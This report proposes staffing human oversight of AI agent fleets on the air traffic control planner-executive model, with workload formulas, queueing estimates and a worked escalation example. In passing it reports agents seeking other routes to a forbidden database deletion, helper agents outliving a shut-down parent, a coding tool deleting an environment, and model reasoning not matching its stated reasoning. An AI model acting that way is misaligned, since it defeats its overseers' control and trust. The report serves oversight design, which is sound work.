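# Staffing human oversight of AI agent fleets on the air traffic control model

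## How air traffic controllers share work, and why agent fleets raise a similar problem

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Organisations have begun to run agents in fleets, groups that do the same kind of work under the same permissions, and somebody has to supervise them. Air traffic control is one of the few fields with long experience of a comparable job. Controllers watch many aircraft at once, traffic rises and falls over the day, and trained staff are scarce. Controllers cope by dividing the sky into blocks, putting two people with different jobs on each busy block, and changing the number of blocks as traffic changes.

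An organisation could staff the supervision of its AI agents the way air traffic control is staffed, but the full scheme is still a proposal. Aviation authorities have documented how controllers divide their work, and control centres follow this practice every day. Researchers have only begun to study people who supervise several agents, so applying the aviation model to agents relies on inference.

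Schwab (2026) made this comparison earlier in *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model*, where he urged software companies to give developers who supervise coding agents the protections that controllers have. He recommends that two accountable people share one supervision window of about two hours a day for high-risk work, keep to a single domain, write handoff notes and stop on time. He draws on the rules for controllers' hours and on his own exhaustion after running several agent sessions side by side, so his piece is informed opinion. He doesn't cover how the two controllers divide the work, which matters most for staffing.

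### Sectors, planners and executives

A sector is the block of airspace that one controller or team of controllers is responsible for. Control centres divide their airspace into sectors because one working position usually cannot handle all the traffic safely. The number of sectors depends on the size of the airspace, the amount and complexity of the expected traffic, and the weather, according to *The Area Controller*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety. In *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Finck estimates that a controller in a conventional sector has 10 to 15 aircraft under control on average.

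Controllers work in a loop of scanning, planning and executing. While scanning, the controller spends a second or two on each aircraft and looks for trouble, such as two flights on converging paths or a flight that has strayed from its clearance (permission to fly a given route or height). There is no strict rule for how often to check each aircraft, but according to SKYbrary, controllers try to leave none unattended for more than a minute. When the controller finds a possible conflict, they work out how close the two aircraft will come and compare that with the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow, plus a small buffer for uncertainty. If the gap is too small, the controller plans a remedy, such as a change of height, direction or speed, gives the instruction, and goes back to scanning. This continues until the next break, normally after one or two hours.

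Two people usually share this loop. The executive controller talks to the pilots, and the planner controller talks to everybody else. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* describes the microphone as the executive's main tool and the telephone as the planner's. The executive keeps aircraft apart, issues clearances, and checks that pilots comply. The executive also follows the planner's plan, but can discuss and change it. The planner's work is meant to spare the executive surprises. The planner looks for conflicts before the aircraft arrive, drafts a plan to resolve them, and agrees with neighbouring sectors on how each flight will enter and leave. The planner also negotiates passage through military and other restricted areas, and warns neighbouring sectors and the supervisor of emergencies.

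In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, uses other names for much the same two roles. The controller in the "radar position" is in direct contact with aircraft and uses radar to keep them separated. The controller in the "radar associate position", which controllers often call the D-side, handles phone calls with other sectors, uses planning software to organise the flow, and arranges any handoffs (transfers of responsibility for a flight from one sector to the next) that the computer does not automate. Usually one planner works with one executive, though SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership, also describes a planner who supports two executives in different sectors.

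### One flight, two conflicts

SKYbrary uses an imaginary flight, IVB995, to illustrate how controllers divide their work. The aircraft is flying at flight level (FL) 320, or about 32,000 feet, since flight levels are given in hundreds of feet. Its crew wants to climb to FL 400, and it will leave the sector at a point named FIREX.

The planner starts before IVB995 arrives, with only an estimate and a planned route. FL 400 is not free at FIREX, because another flight, ABC123, is already cruising at that level and will leave by the same point. The planner therefore sets IVB995's exit level at FL 380. To reach that level, the aircraft must climb through FL 360, where a third flight, DJK0905, will cross its path, so the planner advises the executive to clear IVB995 only to FL 340 at first. These two entries in the plan deal with both conflicts before anyone has spoken to the pilot.

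A few minutes later the pilot calls in. The executive confirms that the crew still wants FL 400 and clears the flight to FL 340. Even if the executive then became too busy to do anything more, IVB995 would level off 2,000 feet below DJK0905 and the two could not collide. The planner's figure is a good one because it is safe however fast the aircraft climbs.

The executive can see how fast IVB995 is climbing, and after a few minutes the rate looks high enough for it to go straight on to FL 380. The executive suggests this to the planner, who agrees it is feasible. The pilot confirms that the aircraft can keep up the rate, and the executive clears the climb. The executive then notices that IVB995 and DJK0905 will diverge after FIREX. A direct route would let IVB995 reach its requested level, FL 400, earlier, so the executive asks the planner to arrange one with the next sector. The planner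 phones and gets approval. The executive clears IVB995 onto the direct route once it is above DJK0905, and to FL 400 once it is safely apart from ABC123.

SKYbrary adds that the same traffic could be handled in other ways. The order of events carries over to other work. One person makes a cautious plan early, with little information, then someone watching the actual situation makes a better one later, and the two talk each time the plan changes.

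### Two equals and a supervisor

According to SKYbrary, the executive and the planner have equal authority unless local procedures state otherwise, unlike an airline crew, in which the pilot in command makes the final decision. Their titles can obscure this, because an "executive" and a planner who sets the levels could each sound like the other's boss. The FAA goes further in *Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the order that governs controllers' work, stating that there are "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" between positions. The lists of duties for the radar and radar associate positions both begin with ensuring separation, and both include giving control instructions. The tasks also stay the same whether one, two or three people are working the sector, so a controller working alone must do all of them.

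Because the two controllers are equals, each can check the other. The planner may catch a slip in a clearance, and the executive may spot a need for coordination that the planner has missed. Controllers call this the four-eye principle. According to SKYbrary, cross-checking often proves a good barrier against hazards, but it is not, and cannot be, a formal part of either person's duties. It is presumably also the first thing to suffer when both people are busy. An organisation that copies the pair should welcome mutual checking but not count it as a safeguard.

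The watch supervisor, one tier above the pair, assigns people to positions and manages traffic volume under the FAA's *Watch Supervision-Terminal/En Route*. According to SKYbrary's *The ATC Shift Supervisor* (2022), international standards do not define the job, so it varies between countries and between units, but the supervisor usually makes the final decision on how many sectors to open.

A supervisor can split a sector, or the two roles within it, among more people. This gives each person less traffic but creates a new boundary, which SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* (2025) warns increases coordination between sectors. When traffic falls, supervisors combine sectors or roles under fewer people, because quiet positions waste staff and too little traffic makes people prone to lapses.

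Centres use both tools heavily. *Operational Dynamic Configuration Analysis* (Lai and Zelinski, 2010), a NASA study of one day at Kansas City Center in February 2007, found that the number of open sectors ranged from 7 to 35 and rose and fell with the number of aircraft, with a correlation above 0.95.

### One person, many agents

Starting an agent takes only a short written instruction, but judging its work requires reading, and a person can read only one thing at a time. A supervisor can therefore start ten agents in a morning and be unable to keep up with their work that afternoon.

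The best direct evidence comes from programmers. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research, who all regularly ran several coding agents side by side. Eight of the 14 reported running three at once, the most common number. Even with so few agents, people missed ones that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, forgot which session was doing what, and struggled to resume their work after an interruption.

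The researchers then built a planning screen, a log and a dashboard, and had 16 developers do matched tasks with and without them. With the tools, participants completed tickets (small units of programming work) at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak on average. Neither their sense of control nor their sense of success in redirecting agents improved significantly. The sample was small and the tasks were short, but the pattern matters for staffing because a dashboard can raise the number of agents one person tracks without making any of the work easier to judge.

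*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) frames oversight of a continuously running fleet as a matter of allocating scarce attention, with clear rules for when an agent should stop and ask, because no single supervisor can review every decision. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call what happens otherwise oversight saturation. Reviewers come to trust output they have not examined, repeated approval requests wear them down, and review becomes a reflex. This can go on long before any particular failure gets through, so a lack of recorded failures is poor evidence that the reviewers are coping.

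*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that humans need to supervise agents during execution as well as review their finished work, because reviewers of outputs miss errors that AI systems make, and some agent actions have already done harm or can't be undone by the time there is an output to review. Some software teams are also moving checks to before the work is done. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) describes one team that uses planning agents to detect when another agent has drifted from the intended plan, and others that check architecture plans and diagrams instead of every line of code. As far as the accounts show, none of these teams meant to imitate air traffic control, but they too have made looking ahead and watching separate jobs.

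### Four layers for agents

In the proposal, a supervision area is the counterpart of an air traffic sector: the fleet or fleets that one person or team is responsible for. Each area has four layers of oversight.

| Layer | Counterpart in air traffic control | Work with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Conflict-detection tools and safety nets | Software tests plans, actions and outputs against fixed rules and blocks those that break them |
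| Planner | Planner controller, or radar associate | A person looks ahead, screens plans and outputs, and arranges matters with other supervision areas |
| Executive | Executive controller, or radar position | A person watches live work and instructs, pauses or stops agents |
| Watch supervisor | Watch or shift supervisor | A person assigns positions and decides when to split or combine them |

Controllers already use software for the bottom layer, with different tools looking different lengths of time ahead. Finck lists a planning tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 to 30 minutes ahead, a tactical tool that tests clearances 5 to 8 minutes ahead, and an alarm that gives 1 to 2 minutes' warning that two aircraft are about to come too close. The alarm is a safety net that controllers do not rely on in normal work. Automatic checks on agents could follow the same pattern, with some software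 helping the planner sort plans early and other software blocking forbidden actions at the last moment.

In a hypothetical example of how the layers would work together, a coding agent submits a plan to rename a field in a customer database that evening. The automatic check finds that the agent has permission. The planner sees that agents in a billing fleet will be reading the same field until midnight, so the planner returns the plan, narrowed to copying the field for now, and agrees a time for the rename with the people who supervise billing. That evening the executive notices that the billing run has finished early, checks with the planner, and lets the agent rename the field. The copy corresponds to FL 340 because it is safe whatever the billing agents do, and the early rename corresponds to the climb to FL 380. As in the control room, the planner and the executive would both be responsible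 for the whole area, and neither would be the other's superior.

### Where agents differ from aircraft

Most agents can wait, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so agent supervisors have a way to relieve overload that controllers lack. The nearest equivalent in aviation is to restrict how many flights may enter a sector, which SKYbrary calls the last line of defence against overload and which usually causes delays. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations slow the work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the review load exceeds what people can sustain. Pausing an agent may not stop all its work, though. Reid and colleagues also warn that some agents launch helper agents, which can keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them.

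Agents also act faster than aircraft. A controller who looks at every flight once a minute will usually be in time to intervene. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40, so one person cannot keep up with even one agent. Most of those lines are harmless, and an executive does not need to read them all. But an agent can delete a file in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to stop it. Only an automatic block or an earlier decision by the planner can protect against actions like that.

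A third gap is that agents have no agreed equivalent of the separation minimum, which defines when two aircraft are too close. Controllers rely on that minimum for everything from the planner's levels to the short-term alarm. Two agents might edit the same file, write to the same customer or spend from the same budget, and whether that is dangerous depends on the work. An organisation can set local rules, such as barring two agents from changing the same record within an hour, but it will be guessing at the right interval. It also can't count near misses, as aviation does, until it decides what counts as one.

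Finally, copies of one model can fail in the same way. Different crews fly the aircraft in a sector, so their mistakes are largely independent unless they share a cause such as a thunderstorm. A fleet may consist of a hundred copies of the same model, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual input can make them all fail at once.

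*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) quantifies the effect for forecasting questions. The errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.679. By a standard formula, N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4. With agents built on different models, the correlation fell to 0.396, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that mixing models does not fully solve the problem, with errors more alike among larger models and among models from the same company.

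The exact figures from forecasting may not transfer to office work. If the pattern does, it makes staffing harder in two ways. Problems will tend to arrive in bursts, so a supervision area with a manageable average workload per hour can overload its executive in ten minutes. And when the automatic checks include a language model from the same family as the agents, that model may miss the errors it is meant to catch.

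## Measuring how much attention a fleet needs

Agents differ in how often they need a person and how long each request takes, so the simplest staffing rule, a fixed number of agents per person, can leave some people with far more work than others. An agent that tidies old code might produce something to review about once an hour, most of it trivial. An agent that changes servers might ask less often but need ten minutes of careful reading each time. One person could perhaps supervise thirty agents of the first kind, but not thirty of the second.

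A count also misses changes over time. The same thirty agents need more attention in the week after their model changes, or when customers send unusual requests. A better measure is attention load, the minutes of human work a supervision area requires per hour.

### How the FAA revised its sector alerts

American air traffic control has already replaced a simple proxy with a measure of workload. The FAA gives each sector a number, the Monitor Alert Parameter, that triggers a warning when the sector may soon be too busy to run efficiently. Under a 1995 method, the FAA based this number on the average time flights spent in the sector. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) announced a replacement, a workload model the agency developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

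The notice lists the faults of the old method. Flight time did not reflect the complexity of a sector's traffic or the work it caused, and the calculation did not account for changes in a sector over the years. It also covered only single sectors, although centres often run several as one. A count of agents has the same faults. A company may know from experience that one person can supervise thirty refund agents, but that tells it little about whether one person can supervise ten refund agents and ten infrastructure agents.

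Under the FAA's current rule, *Monitor Alert Parameter*, each centre's traffic management staff set the software to look at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. An alert does not trigger any action automatically. The staff first analyse the period and estimate the effect. After a red alert, they always notify the people working the affected area and recommend an action. After a yellow alert, they do so only if the analysis shows that abnormal operations will degrade the service.

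Staff can also adjust the trigger number for thunderstorms, turbulence or a failed navigation aid, and can raise it when conditions are favourable. Changing the baseline requires the traffic managers and the people who run that part of the airspace to agree and record their reasons. Centres log each red alert, with the action taken and the staffing at the time, and keep the log for 45 days. If the same sector sets off alerts at the same time every day, the centre must look for a lasting remedy, such as redrawing the sector.

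An organisation that runs agents could copy most of this procedure. It could lower its trigger after a model update or when an inexperienced reviewer is on duty, and it could investigate a fleet that overloads its supervisors every Monday. Forecasting would be harder because an employee can launch ten agents without notice, whereas airlines file flight plans in advance. Scheduled jobs, ticket backlogs and the usual hourly volume of refunds would give some warning, though probably less than the FAA gets.

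*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* gives another reason to look ahead. It argues that limits on agents' use of resources often take effect only after an agent has spent the money or done something irreversible. It counts human attention among those resources and calls for software that predicts their use and intervenes earlier.

Neither the 2018 notice nor the current rule gives the formula that the FAA's workload model uses. The FAA's experience is a good reason to measure workload, but the formula for agents has to come from another source.

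### Fan-out: how many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar problem. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure they called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it going again:

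Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can manage 10 robots, so the fan-out is 10. While the person helps one robot, the other nine are working.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike, that the person loses nothing by switching between them, that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with another, and that the person works every minute of the hour. Real supervision breaks all of these assumptions. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, for example, struggled to resume their work after an interruption. Fan-out is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise.

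Neglect time is also harder to measure for an AI agent. A robot's performance visibly drops when it gets stuck against a wall, but a software agent can misunderstand its task and carry on producing plausible work for hours. It is easy to record how long an agent runs before it asks for help, but that may be much longer than anyone should leave it alone.

### The load formula

Fan-out works for machines of one kind. For a mixture of fleets it is easier to add up minutes. An "item" here is any plan, action or output that an agent submits for a person to look at. The planner screens every item and escalates some of them to the executive, who makes a decision:

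Attention load = agents × items per agent-hour × (screening minutes + share escalated × decision minutes)

The first term in the brackets is the planner's load and the second is the executive's. The formula applies ordinary workload arithmetic to the proposed roles and has not been tested on real fleets.

A hypothetical company has three fleets, one for code maintenance, one for customer refunds and one for infrastructure (the servers and networks that everything else runs on). All figures are illustrative and describe the company's busiest hour.

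| | Fleet A: code maintenance | Fleet B: refunds | Fleet C: infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Items per agent-hour | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Screening minutes per item | 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Share escalated | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Minutes per decision | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Planner load (minutes per hour)** | **24** | **24** | **15** |
| **Executive load (minutes per hour)** | **24** | **12** | **24** |

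In Fleet A, 30 agents each submit 0.8 items an hour, for a total of 24 items. The planner spends one minute on each, or 24 minutes. A quarter of the items, six, go to the executive, who spends four minutes on each, or another 24 minutes.

Fleet C has a third as many agents as Fleet A and submits only six items an hour, yet it takes as much of the executive's time. Across both roles, each code agent needs 1.6 minutes of attention an hour, each refund agent 1.8 and each infrastructure agent 3.9. If the company had assigned thirty agents to each person, one person would have had 48 minutes of work an hour from Fleet A and the other 75 minutes from Fleets B and C.

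The load can also change while the number of agents stays the same. If a model update made Fleet A's agents less reliable and the planner had to escalate 40% of their items instead of 25%, the executive's load from that fleet would rise from 24 minutes to about 38.

A company could get most of the formula's inputs from logs. Decision times should be averages, not medians, because a rare decision that takes forty minutes is part of the load. Time stamps can overstate decision times, since a reviewer may open an item and then go to a meeting. Even with accurate inputs, the formula will tend to underestimate the load because it omits the effort of switching between items, the conversations between planner and executive, and the time the executive spends watching.

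### The working limit

The formula omits some of the work, so a staffing plan should not fill all sixty minutes. The example limits one person to 42 minutes per hour, or 70%. This limit comes from a convention in European airspace capacity studies, usually attributed to EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The convention treats a controller as overloaded once recorded tasks take up more than 70% of the time. The usual explanation is that the other 18 minutes are for work that is hard to record, such as general scanning, and for short recovery.

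Whether 70% is the right limit for reviewing agents is unknown. Reading unfamiliar code or contracts may be more tiring than giving routine clearances, which would justify a lower limit, and reviewers' accuracy may fall with fatigue well before they run out of time. But most agents can wait, so a brief overload may do less harm than it would in air traffic control. The 42 minutes are a starting value that a company should revise once it has its own records.

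With this limit, the company can convert the load back into a number of agents, which is easy to show on a dashboard. One person doing both jobs could supervise at most 26 code agents, 23 refund agents or 10 infrastructure agents. Fan-out would have given 37 for code agents because it allows the person no slack.

### Why the last few minutes are so costly

Spare time also keeps queues short, because escalations arrive unevenly. An executive may have nothing to decide for ten minutes and then get four requests at once, and the idle minutes can't be saved up for the burst. The busier executives are on average, the less time they have to catch up.

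Queueing theory gives a simple estimate for one executive who takes requests in order of arrival. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that decision times vary widely, with many short decisions and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If "use" is the share of the hour that decisions take up, then:

Average wait = average decision time × use / (1 − use)

For decisions that average four minutes, the waits are as follows.

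| Use of the executive's time | Decision work per hour | Average wait before a decision starts | Average number of requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.5 |
| 70% | 42 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.6 |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 36 minutes | 8.1 |

Raising the executive's load from 50% to 70% adds 12 minutes of work and about five minutes to the average wait. The next 12 minutes of work add almost 27 minutes to the wait. At 100% the formula has no finite answer, because the queue keeps growing for as long as the peak lasts. One executive therefore could not keep up with all three illustrative fleets, even though their executive loads add up to exactly 60 minutes.

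These waits are rough estimates. They would be half as long if every decision took exactly four minutes. They would be longer if requests came in bursts, which is likely when copies of one model all have trouble with the same unusual input. In a small fleet, the longest waits would be somewhat shorter, since agents waiting for an answer usually stop submitting new items.

An average also doesn't show which requests are waiting. In the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and its failures, quotes an engineer who compares agents to children. One child wants a juice box opened and another has cut a finger, but both call for help with the same alarm. If the planner marks urgent requests, the executive can take those first and shorten the waits that matter most. The total work stays the same, and the less urgent agents wait longer.

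### What Anthropic found among its own staff

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on how agents use up people's attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' interactive Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. This measures how long agents sit idle, which is not quite the same as how overloaded people are, since it presumably includes time when an agent has finished its task and its user is at lunch. Hochstein also points out that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.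 Accepting some idle time may be a sensible way to keep queues short.

The researchers also found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour their users worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. According to a Spanish-language account, Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each employee, added up the running time of agents and their helper agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes.

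A six-to-one ratio of hours therefore means about 240 agent-hours per employee per week. Six agents running during office hours would produce that total, but so would one or two running day and night. The two arrangements could need very different amounts of supervision, so even that ratio is a poor guide to staffing.

The estimates of reading time are closer to what a staffing plan needs. The researchers calculated how long an employee would take to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit in which language models produce text.

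| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Sales | 35 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the week's output. Reading all of it would take about 440 hours, and a week has only 168. Code is slower to read than prose, so engineers could need even longer, although much of what agents write along the way is of no interest.

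The result of the load formula depends heavily on the depth of review. The planner for the illustrative Fleet A spends one minute on each item, enough to read 20 to 40 lines of code at the speeds that Long and colleagues cite. If a typical item were a 300-line change, reading it in full would take 7.5 to 15 minutes, and 24 such items an hour would keep three to six people reading without a break. In one minute, the planner can only look at a summary, the test results and perhaps the riskiest lines. That may be enough, but the depth of review is a choice, and a manager can make an overloaded fleet look manageable by entering fewer screening minutes. The company should record both the time allowed for a review and what the reviewer is expected to check in that time.

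Anthropic's staff have responded to the large volume of output partly by building tools to manage it. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein reports that the share was 29% in the infrastructure group. His examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests and people who write performance reviews for agents. A share of sessions doesn't convert neatly into minutes of a person's day, but the load formula has no term for this work. A company that expects its planners to improve the dashboards during their 18 spare minutes is counting those minutes twice.

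The study covers only Anthropic, whose employees build the product they are using and have good reason to use it heavily. Diario TI notes that the researchers do not regard the company as representative of most firms. Employees also chose whether to adopt agents, so those with the most ambitious projects may have adopted them first. Hours of agent activity do not measure the value of the work. The researchers found no significant difference between human and AI code in how often people later deleted or reversed it, but they acknowledge that these measures miss other kinds of defect. Other companies should expect the same kind of bottleneck and measure their own numbers.

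### Capping the load by pausing agents

When the forecast load exceeds the limit, a company can add people or run fewer agents. A paused agent submits nothing, so pausing caps the load almost immediately, as long as any helper agents stop too.

The load formula shows which pauses would help. Suppose the illustrative company has one executive for all three fleets and must cut the load from 60 minutes to 42. It could pause 8 of the 10 infrastructure agents or 23 of the 30 code agents. Pausing the whole refund fleet would save only 12 of the 18 minutes needed.

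Pausing agents mostly postpones work. If 23 code agents all resume at five o'clock, their items may arrive together and overload the evening shift, so the company should restart them a few at a time. Pausing works best for a short peak, or for tasks the company can leave undone.

The safest moment to pause an agent is before it starts a task, because a pause partway through can do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old format and some in the new, and other programs may fail when they read them. A paused agent may also be holding a file or a server that other agents need. If an agent is restoring a failed service, customers stay cut off while it waits. If a pause lasts for hours, the plan the planner approved may no longer fit the situation, so somebody has to screen it again.

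Shutting an agent down completely can be more disruptive than pausing it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that termination may discard the agent's unfinished plans and what it has learned about its task. The paper recommends work on ways to save this state so that an agent can resume later.

Each fleet therefore needs a rule, written before the first overload, that states at what points in their work its agents can pause and for how long. In the example, code maintenance could wait overnight. Refunds could wait until shortly before the date promised to the customer. Infrastructure agents could pause between changes but never during one, and an agent dealing with an outage would not pause at all.

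Such rules limit how far pausing agents can replace staff. In a busy hour, the company may be unable to pause the eight infrastructure agents, which looked like the smallest cut, because several of them may be in the middle of a change. If it also has refunds due that day, it has to pause the 23 code agents instead. The executive's workload would then be just under the limit, while a single planner for the three fleets would still have about 45 minutes of work an hour, and more than three-quarters of the code fleet would be idle.

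## The planner: screening agent work before it reaches the executive

In the load formula, the executive handles only the items that the planner escalates. An executive who decided on every item would need to do 96 minutes of work an hour for the illustrative code fleet, 120 for refunds and 48 for infrastructure, all above the working limit of 42 minutes.

A planner for agents can change work before it starts as well as filter it, just as the planner for flight IVB995 had dealt with both conflicts before the pilot called in. The proposed procedure below adapts this idea from aviation, and some of its parts already exist in commercial agent software.

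### The planner's procedure

1. **Check the task and the permissions.** Before an agent starts, the planner reads the task and compares it with what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that moves log files does not need the right to delete databases, so the planner removes that right for the task.
2. **Look for conflicts.** The planner compares the plan with a schedule of the records, servers and budgets that other agents will use in the same period. Software can find the overlaps, and the planner judges which of them matter. If another supervision area is involved, the two planners agree on a time.
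3. **Set conditions for completion.** The planner writes down which observable results count as finished, when the agent must be done, and what should make it stop early. "Upgrade the database" is too vague. "Twenty test refunds go through on the new version by midnight" is something software can confirm.
4. **Clear, return or escalate.** A cleared item goes ahead under those conditions. A returned item goes back to the agent with a reason, and an escalated one goes to the executive.

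Later items from the same agent, such as a changed plan or a finished output, go through the same steps but should take less time, because the planner can compare them with conditions that already exist.

Software can do much of the permission check. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described his company's approach to The Register. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon has fixed rules against destructive actions and a limit on each agent's privileges. It also generates narrower permissions based on the task and the user's intent. With layers like these, a planner would mainly review exceptions, such as a task that needs a permission its agent does not normally have.

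The planner should also check the facts that a plan relies on. Fortune (2026) reported on research into agents that reason for a long time without looking at the system they are working on. Their assumptions drift from the system's real state, and they then issue commands based on those assumptions. If a plan depends on last night's backup having succeeded, for example, the planner should open the backup log to confirm that it did.

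When a planner returns an item to an agent, explaining why can help. Brandwine described an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and fixates on deleting and recreating it. If the agent is told only that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do so. Amazon got much better results by explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, a French account of the interview, adds that he recommends putting this constraint in the original instruction. Neither account gives figures, but a one-sentence explanation takes little effort. The planner should also check whether the new plan reaches the same harmful step another way.

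Returns also add work. If the planner returns one item in five and each comes back once, the planner has 20% more items to screen. A limit of one return per item stops the agent and the planner from sending the same item back and forth repeatedly.

### A rule for sorting items

The planner needs a rule that gives roughly the same answer for the same action at any time of day. The proposed rule depends on whether the company can undo the action, how much harm the action could do, and how sure the planner is of its effects.

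An action is reversible if staff have a tested way to restore the earlier state before serious harm occurs. A backup that nobody has restored does not count. The size of the harm depends on the worst plausible result if the item is wrong, and each fleet needs its own definitions of small, moderate and large harm. For the infrastructure fleet, small harm could mean that no customer would notice, moderate harm an interruption of up to 15 minutes, and large harm a longer interruption or any loss of data.

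| | Small harm | Moderate harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Clear | Clear | Escalate |
| **Irreversible** | Clear | Escalate | Escalate |

If the planner can't tell what an item will do, the planner returns it with a question. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the planner moves the item one column to the right. A reversible change with moderate possible harm then goes to the executive, as does an irreversible change whose possible harm seemed small.

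Governments and companies have arrived at similar criteria. In a companion volume to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe Singapore's official framework for managing agents. The framework names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. The table covers stakes and reversibility, and outlier behaviour is one reason for doubt. For user-defined boundaries, the company needs a separate list of items that always go to the executive, such as any change to payroll.

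Bengio and colleagues also compare the approval tiers on several agent platforms. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, asks users to confirm actions with real consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person can change the details or add context before the action runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

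These products pause an agent's work and provide buttons for reviewing it, but a company still has to decide who does the reviewing. The sorting rule divides that work between two people.

### One change from Fleet C

At 2 p.m., an agent in the illustrative infrastructure fleet submits a plan to upgrade the database that holds refund records. Starting at 8 p.m., the agent would shut the database down, install the new version and restart it. The automatic checks find no broken rules.

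The planner sees that the agent has permission to delete databases, which this task does not require, and removes that permission. In one real case, an AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud division deleted and recreated an entire coding environment, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) names the tool as Kiro and reports that engineers had let it make changes with minimal oversight. Amazon described the problem as one of user access control, which this part of the procedure is meant to address.

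The planner then finds two faults in the plan. The plan relies on last night's backup, but the log shows that the backup failed. Refund agents will also be writing to the database until 22:00. The planner agrees a new start time of 22:30 with the refund area and returns the plan, giving both reasons. The planner also requires the agent to make a new backup, restore it on a test server, upgrade that copy and run 20 test refunds on it. The agent must also keep the old database for a week.

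When the agent resubmits its plan, the planner splits it. The backup and the rehearsal on the test server are reversible and could do little harm, so the planner clears them at once. The switch of live refunds to the new database could lose customer records, so the planner sends that part to the executive. Clearing only the first part corresponds to clearing IVB995 only to FL 340.

The planner sends the executive this package at 21:30, after the rehearsal.

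| What an escalation must contain | In this case |
|---|---|
| The decision and the options | Switch refunds to the upgraded database tonight, or wait until tomorrow |
| The deadline, and what happens without an answer | 22:20; the old database stays in use |
| The reason for escalating | Possible loss of refund records |
| What will change, and for whom | Refunds stop from 22:30 to 22:50; the refund area has agreed |
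| Evidence | The backup restored with every record; 19 of 20 test refunds passed; the other used an expired test card |
| What nobody has checked | Speed under a full day's traffic |
| The way back, and when it closes | Ten minutes to return to the old database; after refunds restart at 22:50, going back would lose new records |
| The planner's recommendation | Go ahead |

The second-to-last row is easy to leave out, but many changes can be undone only up to a certain point, and the executive needs to know when that is. In this case, the executive approves the switch but restarts the refund agents with only five refunds, so staff can re-enter the records by hand if something is wrong.

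Part of the package resembles the Minimal Explanation Packet, a proposal that Bengio and colleagues describe. The packet combines a summary of the agent's plan, a record of each tool's inputs and outputs, and signs of whether the agent complied with policy. The planner's version adds the decision, its deadline and how to reverse it. Its evidence should come from logs and tests, because an agent's explanation may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its answer.

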